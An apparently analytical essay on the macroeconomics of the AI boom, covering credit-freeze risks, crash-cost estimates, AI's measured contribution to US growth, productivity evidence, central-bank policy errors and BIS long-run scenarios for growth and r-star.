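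A credit freeze "similar" to those of 2008 and March 2020 could mean anything from a few weeks of disruption to a long recession. After 2008, major banks failed or needed rescuing, and many economies took years to recover. In March 2020, credit markets froze for a few weeks and reopened after central banks promised enormous support.

The ECB compares the AI boom to the subprime bubble partly because of technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments. Lichtenberg compared these commitments to those of Citigroup, which took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books in December 2007. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects technology companies to have to record the debt from the data centre boom more gradually than Citigroup did, which would worsen their leverage and credit ratings.

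Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and they ran into trouble when lenders refused to renew the loans. Data centre vehicles often borrow for much longer, so their lenders can't withdraw their money as quickly. The lenders also have more capital to absorb losses. In 2007, some investment banks had about 97 of debt for every 100 of assets, so a 3% loss was enough to ruin them. The fund in the earlier example had 50 of debt for every 150 of loans. These differences make a collapse of the banking system less likely than in 2008, but smaller companies could still face a shortage of credit.

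### How quickly a crisis could develop

Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, expects a correction to move "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes". He thinks connections between financial firms could speed up the losses, and light supervision of non-banks could leave authorities with blind spots (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*).

The BIS (2026) warned that hedge funds and other non-banks can amplify market stress and make it spread faster. A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell some of them on the day their price falls, whereas a bank can often hold a bad loan for years before recognising the loss, and deposit insurance discourages many of its customers from leaving.

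Zhang's argument is convincing for hedge funds and leveraged share funds, but less so for private credit. Most private credit investors can't withdraw at will, and funds often value their loans only every few months, so trouble could develop slowly and stay hidden for longer. Banks can also collapse very quickly. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

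### When high share prices threaten the system

In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June, the IMF's Tobias Adrian (2026) argued that the risk from high share prices depends mostly on whether the profits behind them last. The danger grows if profits disappoint while companies have a lot of debt, especially if the debt outlasts the chips it paid for. He said hyperscalers were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets.

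He did not think AI shares looked like a classic bubble at that point. Earlier in the year, valuations in the S&P 500 had been higher than in about 95% of past periods, but by June the figure had fallen to about 80%, partly because earnings had exceeded expectations. He also said that prices would rise indiscriminately in a bubble, whereas investors were paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling software shares.

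This last point is weaker than it sounds, because investors made similar distinctions in 1999, when many older companies' shares fell while internet shares soared, and still overvalued the internet shares. Adrian's point about earnings is stronger, but it depends on profits that competition could erode. He named open-source models and rivalry between the leading labs as threats. By the autumn, the hyperscalers had taken on more debt and AI companies were cutting prices, although cloud profits were still rising.

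### Estimates of what a crash would cost

Alongside its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF published a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI, investment shrinks and asset prices fall. Global GDP would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and US output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that global growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The two global figures are hard to reconcile. A 1.3-point shortfall in 2028 growth would leave output only 1.1% below the IMF's main forecast if output had been slightly above that forecast beforehand. The IMF did not say how likely the scenario was.

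The OECD's December scenario would take 0.7 percentage points off global growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). It combines a sell-off in AI shares with high energy prices, so AI accounts for only part of the loss. Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao described a third estimate to Yicai. Her scenario assumes a 20% fall in US shares, much greater uncertainty, more expensive credit and a temporary halt to data centre investment.

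| Estimate | Effect on the world economy | Effect on the United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 | GDP 1.8% lower by 2028 | 中财网 |
| IMF | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | n/a | 凤凰网 |
| OECD, including high energy prices | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 | n/a | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Bloomberg | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, or about $1.6 trillion | Growth almost stops | Yicai |

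None of these scenarios is close to the downturn of 2009, when the world economy shrank slightly after growing by more than 5% two years earlier. The OECD's main forecast is global growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, so its scenario would leave growth at 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028.

In the earlier examples, a 20% fall in share prices would reduce US spending by about 0.9% of GDP, and a one-third cut in hyperscalers' capital spending would reduce it by another 0.3%. The total would be roughly 1.2% before workers and suppliers who had lost income cut their own spending. The IMF's figure of a 1.8% loss for the United States is therefore plausible without a banking crisis. Galvao said the loss could be larger than her estimate if the shock disrupted banks.

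### The case for a contained bust

Banks could absorb far larger losses now than before the 2008 global financial crisis. In November the ECB said that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets, and that they had ample liquidity, plenty of capital and healthy profits. Banks could still suffer losses through their ties to non-banks.

The largest borrowers are strong too. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said the big hyperscalers had entered this investment cycle with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网. If they can repay their bonds through a bust, pension funds and insurers will avoid the largest potential losses. Lagarde found that the bond market has coped well with their heavy borrowing so far, but investors were still willing to lend during that period.

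Central banks could respond by cutting interest rates, and their 2026 increases have given them more room to cut. An AI bust would reduce inflation by weakening demand for workers, electricity and chips. But the OECD expects inflation to average 3.7% in the G20 in 2027, which could slow the cuts.

Governments have less room to borrow and spend in a bust than they did after the 2008 crisis. The BIS's *From resilience to robustness?* describes high public debt, growing demands for spending and less favourable financial conditions than in the years after that crisis. A government could still support workers and companies, but borrowing the money would probably cost more than it did then.

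## Why AI makes output and inflation harder to read

Central banks could cut interest rates after an AI bust, but while the boom lasts, they have to work out how much economic growth comes from extra demand and how much from greater capacity to produce. When demand outgrows supply, prices rise and central banks have reason to raise rates. If supply has grown equally, companies can meet the demand without raising prices, and higher rates would needlessly reduce employment and output.

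AI has already raised demand through data centre construction and spending by shareholders, and it has made chips and electricity more expensive. It may also raise supply by making workers more productive, but nobody knows when or by how much.

### How a wrong estimate of potential output leads to a wrong interest rate

Economists often judge interest rates against a simple policy rule. A common version adds half a percentage point to the rate for each percentage point of the output gap.

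Suppose output is 2% above its old trend. A central bank that thinks potential output is still on that trend sees a gap of 2%, so the rule adds 1 percentage point to the interest rate. If AI has raised potential output by 1.5%, the true gap is only 0.5% and the rule should add 0.25 points, so the bank has set its rate 0.75 points too high.

It can also make the opposite mistake by believing in a productivity boom that hasn't happened.

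| What the central bank believes about potential | What has happened to potential | Gap it sees | True gap | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Up 1.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.75 points too high |
| Up 1.5% | Unchanged | 0.5% | 2% | 0.75 points too low |

In the first case, people lose jobs that the economy could have supported. In the second, inflation builds up. Many economists think the US Federal Reserve made the second mistake in the 1970s, when productivity growth had slowed and officials kept overestimating how much the economy could produce.

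Either error should eventually show up in inflation, but changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so a central bank that waits for that evidence will react late. The rule also requires an estimate of r-star, which AI may change over the coming decades.

### How much AI investment adds to US growth

Estimates of how much US growth comes from AI investment range from none to almost all of it, mainly because some don't subtract imports. If a US company pays American builders $100 for work on a data centre, GDP rises by $100. If it buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the import and GDP doesn't change.

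The largest estimates leave out this subtraction. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) attributed nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that a broad measure of technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. By contrast, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put AI's boost to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. The analyst Joseph Politano attributed 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth to AI investment.

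*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to growth, then deducts net imports of computers and parts. Trade data don't show whether a company or a household bought an imported computer, so the economists scaled the imports down using the share of capital goods in trade. The net contribution in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without deducting imports, it would have been 1.18 points, more than half of growth.

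Their software category includes programs unrelated to AI, and their power facilities category includes electrical work for ordinary factories. They left out communication equipment, which includes some of the hardware in data centres but also equipment for mobile phone networks.

Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. He didn't count the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more American labour.

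| Estimate | Period | Imports deducted? | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | First half of 2025 | No | Nearly 92% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | About zero |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | 0.2 points out of 2.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 points out of 2.1 |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50.2% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero, excluding construction |

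Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off annualised US growth in the third quarter, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The accounts subtract these imports only to cancel spending already counted as investment, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI made the economy smaller. Importers were also rushing to bring in goods before a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December, so one quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

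The net figures are more useful for judging the pressure on American workers and factories. Economists often measure underlying demand by adding consumer spending to private fixed investment. This total grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, compared with 4.3% for GDP, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But the total includes the full value of imported servers, so it exaggerates the strain on the US economy.

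The US Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated GDP growth at 3.4%. Because this is an annual rate, the revision raised the level of output by only about 0.2%, which would change the interest rate given by the policy rule by 0.1 percentage points. Uncertainty about potential output has a much larger effect on that rate.

AI also affects demand through household wealth. Bigot and Espic, cited in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, attribute about half of 2025's 2% growth in US consumption to higher wealth. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so this added roughly 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. AI shares account for only part of this wealth effect, but the effect may still have added more to US demand in 2025 than AI investment did once imports are subtracted.

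### Dearer chips, scarcer builders

Computer prices normally fall, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Baker also describes businesses that can't find construction workers and says that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since early 2025.

Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) said that data centres had squeezed out home building, while *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) blamed high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since heavy borrowing by AI companies may push up interest rates. If data centres displace houses, total demand rises by less than the amount spent on AI.

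More expensive chips don't necessarily cause much inflation. If computers make up 1% of household spending, a 13% rise in their price adds 0.13 percentage points to inflation, and only for a year. Jonathan Wright, a former Fed official, expected that the AI boom would not lower inflation in the near term or raise it much, according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed pick faces skepticism over AI-driven growth* (2026).

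Fed officials became more worried about AI's effect on inflation during 2026. In February, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that demand from AI could raise inflation temporarily. By July, AI demand was the main inflation concern of New York Fed President John Williams, according to the financial data site MacroMicro. He argued that the Fed might ignore a temporary shock but could not ignore a lasting rise in demand relative to supply.

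### The BIS bulletin of July 2026

*AI and the global economy*, the bulletin behind much of the Mumbai speech, compares these effects across countries. Aldasoro and colleagues combined national accounts, trade statistics and company data with the IMF's AI preparedness index, which scored 174 countries in 2023. The index gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. They examined whether economies with higher scores had developed differently since 2023.

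On the demand side, spending on data centres and IT factories reached an estimated 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia. AI firms' share of the US stock market rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025.

They also found that real GDP can understate demand in countries that export AI hardware. Suppose a country sells ten chips at 10 each and the price rises to 12. It produces no more chips, so its real GDP stays the same, but it has an extra 20 to spend. Asian chip exporters such as Korea have gained this way, and a central bank there that watched only real GDP would miss some of the pressure on prices.

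The table shows their main comparisons. Some of the details come from Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *Online annex*.

| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business investment since late 2023 | 14 advanced economies | Grew faster where AI preparedness was high |
| Labour productivity, late 2023 to late 2025 | 19 economies | Grew faster where preparedness was high |
| Terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices), late 2023 to late 2025 | 21 economies | Weaker where digital infrastructure was better |
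| Unemployment rate, 2023 to 2025 | Countries with high and low preparedness | Up 0.75 points where preparedness was high, flat where it was low |
| Employment, third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | US sectors | Grew about 0.8 points less in sectors highly exposed to AI |

Total investment was also higher in the better-prepared countries. The bulletin took this as a sign that AI had not displaced housing or public investment, but American housing figures are less reassuring.

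According to the bulletin, AI is likely to push inflation up at first and down later, as productivity gains spread. In standard economic models, households that expect higher incomes start spending before the extra goods exist, which raises prices. The effect is weaker, and may reverse, if the productivity boom exceeds expectations or if people save more because they fear losing their jobs. Gambacorta, one of the bulletin's authors, also argued in a set of slides that AI could lower inflation from the start if people don't fully anticipate the gains.

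These comparisons can't establish that AI caused the differences. Countries that score well on the index tend to be richer and have larger service industries, and several of the samples are small. Unemployment may have risen in the high-scoring group for other reasons, such as earlier increases in interest rates. For US sectors, the measure of exposure is the share of workers who are data scientists. That share is high in technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards.

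The bulletin and its annex also contradict each other on one result. Both compare job vacancies with unemployment to judge how well workers match the available jobs. The bulletin links worse matching to high AI preparedness, because workers may lack the new skills, but the annex links it to low preparedness. With only seven countries in each group, the data probably can't show which is right. If matching does get worse, a central bank may mistake the lasting unemployment for a sign of weak demand.

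The annex attributes the lower bound of the forecast of $3–4 trillion of AI investment by 2030 to Goldman Sachs and the upper bound to Nvidia's chief executive.

The bulletin warns of both policy errors but doesn't say which is more likely or estimate any country's output gap. It supports Hernández de Cos's claim that AI makes economies harder to read, but it doesn't show how much measurement error AI adds.

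### From faster tasks to a more productive economy

Besides the productivity gains of 10–65% in individual tasks, Hernández de Cos cited time savings of 20–50%. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a worker who needs 20% less time for a task can do 25% more of it in an hour, and one who needs half the time can do twice as much.

In one of these studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most.

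But a task is only part of a job. Suppose a software project takes 100 days, of which 30 are spent writing code. If AI makes coding 50% more productive, the coding takes 20 days and the project 90, so the team's output rises by 11%. If the finished code then has to wait for a security check, output may not rise at all. As Soto and colleagues pointed out, bottlenecks and the cost of reorganising a company can absorb much of the gain.

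Economists estimate the effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI takes on by the average cost saving. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by roughly 15%. That gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. BNP Paribas presents this as an upper limit in a review of the research.

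The median estimate in the BIS annex is 0.48 points a year. With Acemoglu's cost saving, AI would have to take on about a third of all tasks within ten years to produce that gain. The median comes from only six studies, four about the United States, one about the euro area and one about the G7 countries. Their estimates differ, so the median is better understood as the middle of a range than as a forecast.

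Five of those six studies also date from 2023 to 2025, before agents could do much paid work on their own. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen sharply. Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low as an estimate of what AI can do, although companies may take years to use those abilities.

Other research is more optimistic. Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio estimated that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025). Labour productivity is a broader measure than TFP because it also rises when each worker has more equipment. TFP growth and additional equipment both increase potential output, but the gain from chips lasts only as long as companies keep replacing them.

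The timing of productivity gains matters as much as their size. If TFP growth rose by half a percentage point tomorrow, potential output would take three years to gain the 1.5% in the interest rate example, while data centres are already adding to demand.

US productivity has been growing well. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, and labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The quarterly productivity estimate predates the upward revision to GDP, so the next one will probably be higher.

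These figures don't prove that AI has raised supply. Productivity usually rises when demand picks up, because companies work their existing staff harder before hiring more. A demand boom can therefore look like a productivity boom for several quarters.

AI should raise productivity first in the sectors that use it most, so data for individual sectors should help. Output per worker in the US information sector, which includes data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector had averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so about six points of that growth were unusual. It produces roughly a twentieth of US output, so those six points added about 0.3 points to national productivity growth. However, Soto and colleagues compared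 groups of sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found little change in their productivity trends.

Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. Statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue, so a law firm that uses AI to do the same work for lower fees can appear to produce less. Companies also spend time and money on training and new processes before they benefit from AI, and measured productivity can fall during that period. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

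In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president reported a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. His staff produced the estimate with a statistical model that sorts the economy into periods of low and high productivity growth. He thought the estimate was too weak a basis for policy.

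### The oil shock of 2026

Fighting with Iran pushed up energy prices in 2026. An oil shock normally raises inflation and reduces output, while an AI investment boom raises both. When the two happen together, the effects on output partly cancel out and the effects on inflation add up.

Suppose the oil shock alone would cut output by 1% and add 1 percentage point to inflation, and the AI boom alone would raise output by 1% and add 0.3 points to inflation. The central bank would see normal output and 1.3 points of extra inflation. It might attribute all the extra inflation to oil and wait for it to pass, as central banks often do with temporary supply shocks. But the 0.3 points will remain as long as AI demand exceeds supply.

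Core inflation, the usual remedy because it excludes food and energy, works less well here. Excluding energy removes household electricity bills, which AI data centres may be raising, so core inflation may omit part of AI's effect along with the oil shock. Higher fuel costs also gradually feed into air fares, deliveries and other prices that core inflation does include.

Recent figures can support different conclusions about inflation. In the third quarter, the Fed's preferred price index rose at an annual rate of 2.1%, close to its 2% target, and the core index rose at 2.5%. But Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier and core prices 3.3% higher, both rates up from September. The twelve-month figures still include the spring's increases, so they show how much prices have risen better than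 how fast they are rising now. They also can't be used to separate the effect of oil from that of AI.

### The Federal Reserve in the 1990s

The Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan is the standard example of a central bank that recognised a productivity boom in time. In 1996 and 1997, unemployment was falling and many economists wanted higher interest rates. Greenspan believed that computers were making companies more productive than the statistics showed, and the Fed raised rates only once in those two years, by a quarter point in March 1997.

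The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* reports that consumer price inflation fell from above 3% in late 1996 to 1.7% by the end of 1997. Productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in the early 1990s to between 2.5% and 3% a year from 1996 to 2004. Greenspan avoided setting rates too high, the mistake described in the earlier example.

His policy was tighter than people often remember. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* explains that the Fed kept its rate roughly unchanged while inflation fell, so the inflation-adjusted rate rose to around 3% in 1997. The Fed then raised rates from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. The episode is therefore a better argument for waiting to raise rates than for cutting them.

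Conditions in 2026 are also less favourable than in the 1990s, when computers were getting cheaper, oil prices fell sharply in 1997 and 1998, and imports from China helped hold down goods prices. Now computers are getting more expensive, oil prices have risen, and the United States is adding tariffs.

Expectations may be the most important difference. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes a disagreement between Kevin Warsh, who was about to become Fed chair, and Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed. Warsh argued that AI justified low rates because it benefited supply, as Greenspan had argued about computers. Goolsbee asked whether the economy was more like 1995, when few people expected the boom, or 1999, when households and investors were already spending the gains.

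The second comparison fits 2026 better. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars before the productivity gains arrive, and share prices already reflect expectations of large profits. In the standard models described in the BIS bulletin, an expected boom like this raises inflation first.

In April, Fed officials thought it was too early to bet on a productivity boom as Greenspan did, according to Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI*. Greenspan could point to falling core inflation as a sign that supply was keeping up with demand. Core inflation was rising in October 2026, but because of the oil shock, the rise is not clear evidence against a productivity boom.

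## Three long-run scenarios for growth and interest rates

Central banks use r-star to judge whether any interest rate is high or low, so a lasting change in it is harder to deal with than a misjudgment of this year's output gap, which they can correct when inflation moves. In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos described three ways AI could change growth and r-star over the coming decades. They come from a box in the BIS annual report, based on a model by Rungcharoenkitkul. The box includes a fourth scenario, business as usual, which Hernández de Cos left out.

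| Scenario | Output growth | Workers' share of income | r-star | Pressure on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% a year | Falls least, if at all | Unchanged | None |
| Bounded productivity boost | Higher by a constant margin | Falls least, if at all | Higher | Upward |
| Self-improving AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Higher | Upward |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but not to zero | Rises, then drops below its old level | Upward, then downward |

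### The model behind the scenarios

In the model, firms produce goods by combining many tasks, and AI can take over a rising share of them. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. Firms pay for the next innovation only if they expect its profits to cover the cost. The BIS produced the scenarios by varying how many tasks AI can automate and how much the rewards for innovation depend on consumer spending.

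A standard growth equation, simpler than the BIS's model, shows why the number of automated tasks matters so much. Suppose output is A × K^a × L^(1 − a), where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and a is the share of tasks that machines do. Workers then receive a share 1 − a of all income. If the workforce stays the same size and capital grows as fast as output, output growth equals productivity growth divided by 1 − a.

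If productivity grows by 1.2% a year and machines do 40% of tasks, output grows by 2% a year. It grows by 4% if machines do 70% of tasks, and by 12% if they do 90%. Growth is faster because machines help produce more machines, and the fixed supply of workers limits this less as machines take over more tasks.

### A bounded productivity boost

Suppose AI raises productivity growth by half a point, the median estimate, from 1.2% to 1.7% a year, while machines still do 40% of tasks. Output growth rises from 2% to 2.8%. Workers still receive 60% of income, so wages also grow by 2.8% a year.

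This scenario assumes a permanent rise in growth, which according to the BIS has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. Computers raised US productivity growth from the mid-1990s, but only for about a decade. A technology that makes the economy 10% more productive over ten years adds about one percentage point a year to growth while it spreads, and nothing afterwards.

To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep speeding up the discovery of new ideas. Chad Jones explains in *AI and Economic Growth* that long-run living standards depend on how many people are looking for ideas, so growth in living standards depends on population growth. AI systems doing research could remove that limit if their number or ability kept growing faster than the human population.

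### Why faster growth raises r-star

A household that consumes 100 this year and expects to consume 102 next year will value an extra dollar less next year, because it will be richer. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, a dollar next year is worth 100/102 of a dollar today, so the household wants about 2% interest before it will save another dollar. If it expects to consume 103, it wants 3%. Impatience raises both figures.

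Firms also push the interest rate up. When productivity grows faster, a new machine earns more, so firms want to borrow more at any given rate. Because households also want to save less, the rate that balances saving and borrowing rises.

If r-star rises from 1% to 2% and the central bank keeps its inflation-adjusted rate at 1%, that rate begins to stimulate the economy. Hernández de Cos warned in June that inflation would probably rise in that case.

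The increase in r-star could still be small. Wachter and Wachter inferred from AI investment that long-term growth could average about 7% a year, but calculated that the risk-free interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. A likely reason is that this growth is very uncertain, which increases demand for safe assets and holds down their interest rates. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets would rise much more, by about three percentage points.

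The historical evidence is also weak. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* acknowledges that estimates of the neutral rate rose with productivity in the late 1990s, but finds little empirical support for a general link between the two. The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its size.

### AI that improves itself

In the second scenario, AI takes over research as well as production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that this could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. One is that firms can copy AI workers, but not people, and use the extra output to make more copies.

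Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double the ability of their AI, and each doubling lets them work twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

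Two organisations measured the acceleration in late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

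OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

Suppose a project consists of 100 hours of such tasks, and the tasks that agents complete take no human time. At a success rate of 23%, people still work 77 hours, so the project goes 1.3 times as fast. At 46% it goes almost 1.9 times as fast, and at 90% ten times. AI's contribution can therefore look modest for a long time and then become enormous, though a few tasks that agents do badly can prevent this. Checking the agents' work also reduces the gains.

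Both measurements make the second scenario more credible than it was a year earlier. They don't prove it, because AI could double the speed of research once and then have little further effect. The scenario can be tested by checking whether the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

Even very fast AI research would not be enough for explosive economic growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. An economy of self-replicating machines needs mines, factories and power stations as well as software. METR and OpenAI measured only the research side. Builders, electricity and advanced chips were scarce in 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered regulation as one of nine objections to explosive growth.

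The growth equation may also overstate growth, because it assumes that machines can replace people fairly easily. Jones and Tonetti, whose work the BIS cites, argue that the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest. In the extreme case, every product needs fixed amounts of two kinds of work. If each kind takes half of the economy's resources, making one of them free only doubles output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the related point that if capital and labour complement each other strongly enough, adding machines can't sustain growth unless technology also keeps making workers more productive.

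Economists disagree about how firm this limit is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth is possible despite such bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. The limit would also be hard to recognise in time. If AI doubled an economy's output over 20 years and then provided no further boost, annual growth would be about 3.5 percentage points higher during those 20 years, which could easily be mistaken for the start of explosive growth.

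Wages could rise or fall. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6% while output rose tenfold, they would earn exactly as much as before. The outcome depends partly on the supply of machines. In simulations for *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises wages by 2.8% when firms can rent as much capital as they want. When capital is fixed, wages fall by 9–10%, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs while machines become more expensive and save firms much less money. A shortage of chips could therefore make the early years of automation worse for workers.

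### The demand bottleneck

In the third scenario, AI works well but the economy eventually runs short of customers. r-star rises and then falls for the following reasons.

1. Automation raises productivity, and firms want to invest more, so r-star rises.
2. Income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it.
3. Consumer spending weakens. Firms expect smaller markets for whatever they might invent or automate next, so they invest less.
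4. Households now want to save more and firms want to borrow less. Only a lower interest rate can balance the two.

Suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%. If workers receive 60 out of every 100 of income and owners receive the rest, total saving is 19. If workers receive 45, it is about 24. In a normal expansion firms would borrow the extra 5, but in this scenario they are cutting back. r-star falls below its pre-AI level because growth has dropped below its old trend while owners still receive a larger share of income.

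Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, found the same rise and fall in a different model. They also identified a cause of high early inflation that is missing from the BIS's account. When automation reduces the demand for workers, full employment may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank could then face fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time.

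The economist Dario Perkins showed that workers' share of GDP has moved closely with estimates of r-star, Reuters reported in June. This is consistent with the scenario, but both have declined for decades, so ageing populations or other slow changes might explain the link. Perkins himself expects AI to help workers and expects their share of income to rise.

### Whether owners' spending could fill the gap

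The money that firms save on wages becomes profits or lower prices, and someone can spend or invest it. Demand falls short only if owners leave some of it unspent and firms decline to invest it.

Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend it all, and owners spend or invest their 40. Automation then raises the owners' share to 43% and potential output to 110. Owners would have to spend or invest 47.3 for the economy to sell everything it can produce. If they stick to 40, output has to fall to 93, the level at which 40 is 43% of the total. Workers' income falls to 53. Fornaro and Wolf's equations give the same 7% fall in output if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate fixed.

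Rich households might stick to 40 because they value wealth for its own sake, as Fornaro and Wolf assume, and firms have little reason to build capacity without customers to use it. Each firm would still automate because, as Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap*, it keeps all the savings but bears only part of the profit lost when the replaced worker spends less. Suppose a firm saves 10 by replacing a worker, and the worker's lost spending reduces the combined profit of ten equal firms, including itself, by 15. The firm that automates bears only 1.5 of this loss, so it gains 8.5, although the ten firms together lose 5.

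A central bank can change its interest rate, however. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, if the bank maintains full employment, the economy booms instead of slumping, and workers eventually consume more than they did before automation. The bank fails only if full employment would require an interest rate well below zero. A government could also tax owners 7.3 and give the money to workers, who would spend it. Alex Imas writes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that the conditions for a shrinking economy are probably too extreme, but that weak demand could slow growth.

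The BIS's bottleneck is harder for a central bank to fix because the long-run slowdown in this scenario comes from firms that have stopped innovating for lack of expected profit, not from ordinary unemployment. Redistribution would address that directly by giving consumers more to spend, as long as the taxes didn't discourage innovation.

### What employment data show so far

A demand bottleneck requires large losses of labour income, which had not appeared by late 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues noted in July that many firms were neither hiring nor firing much while they experimented with AI.

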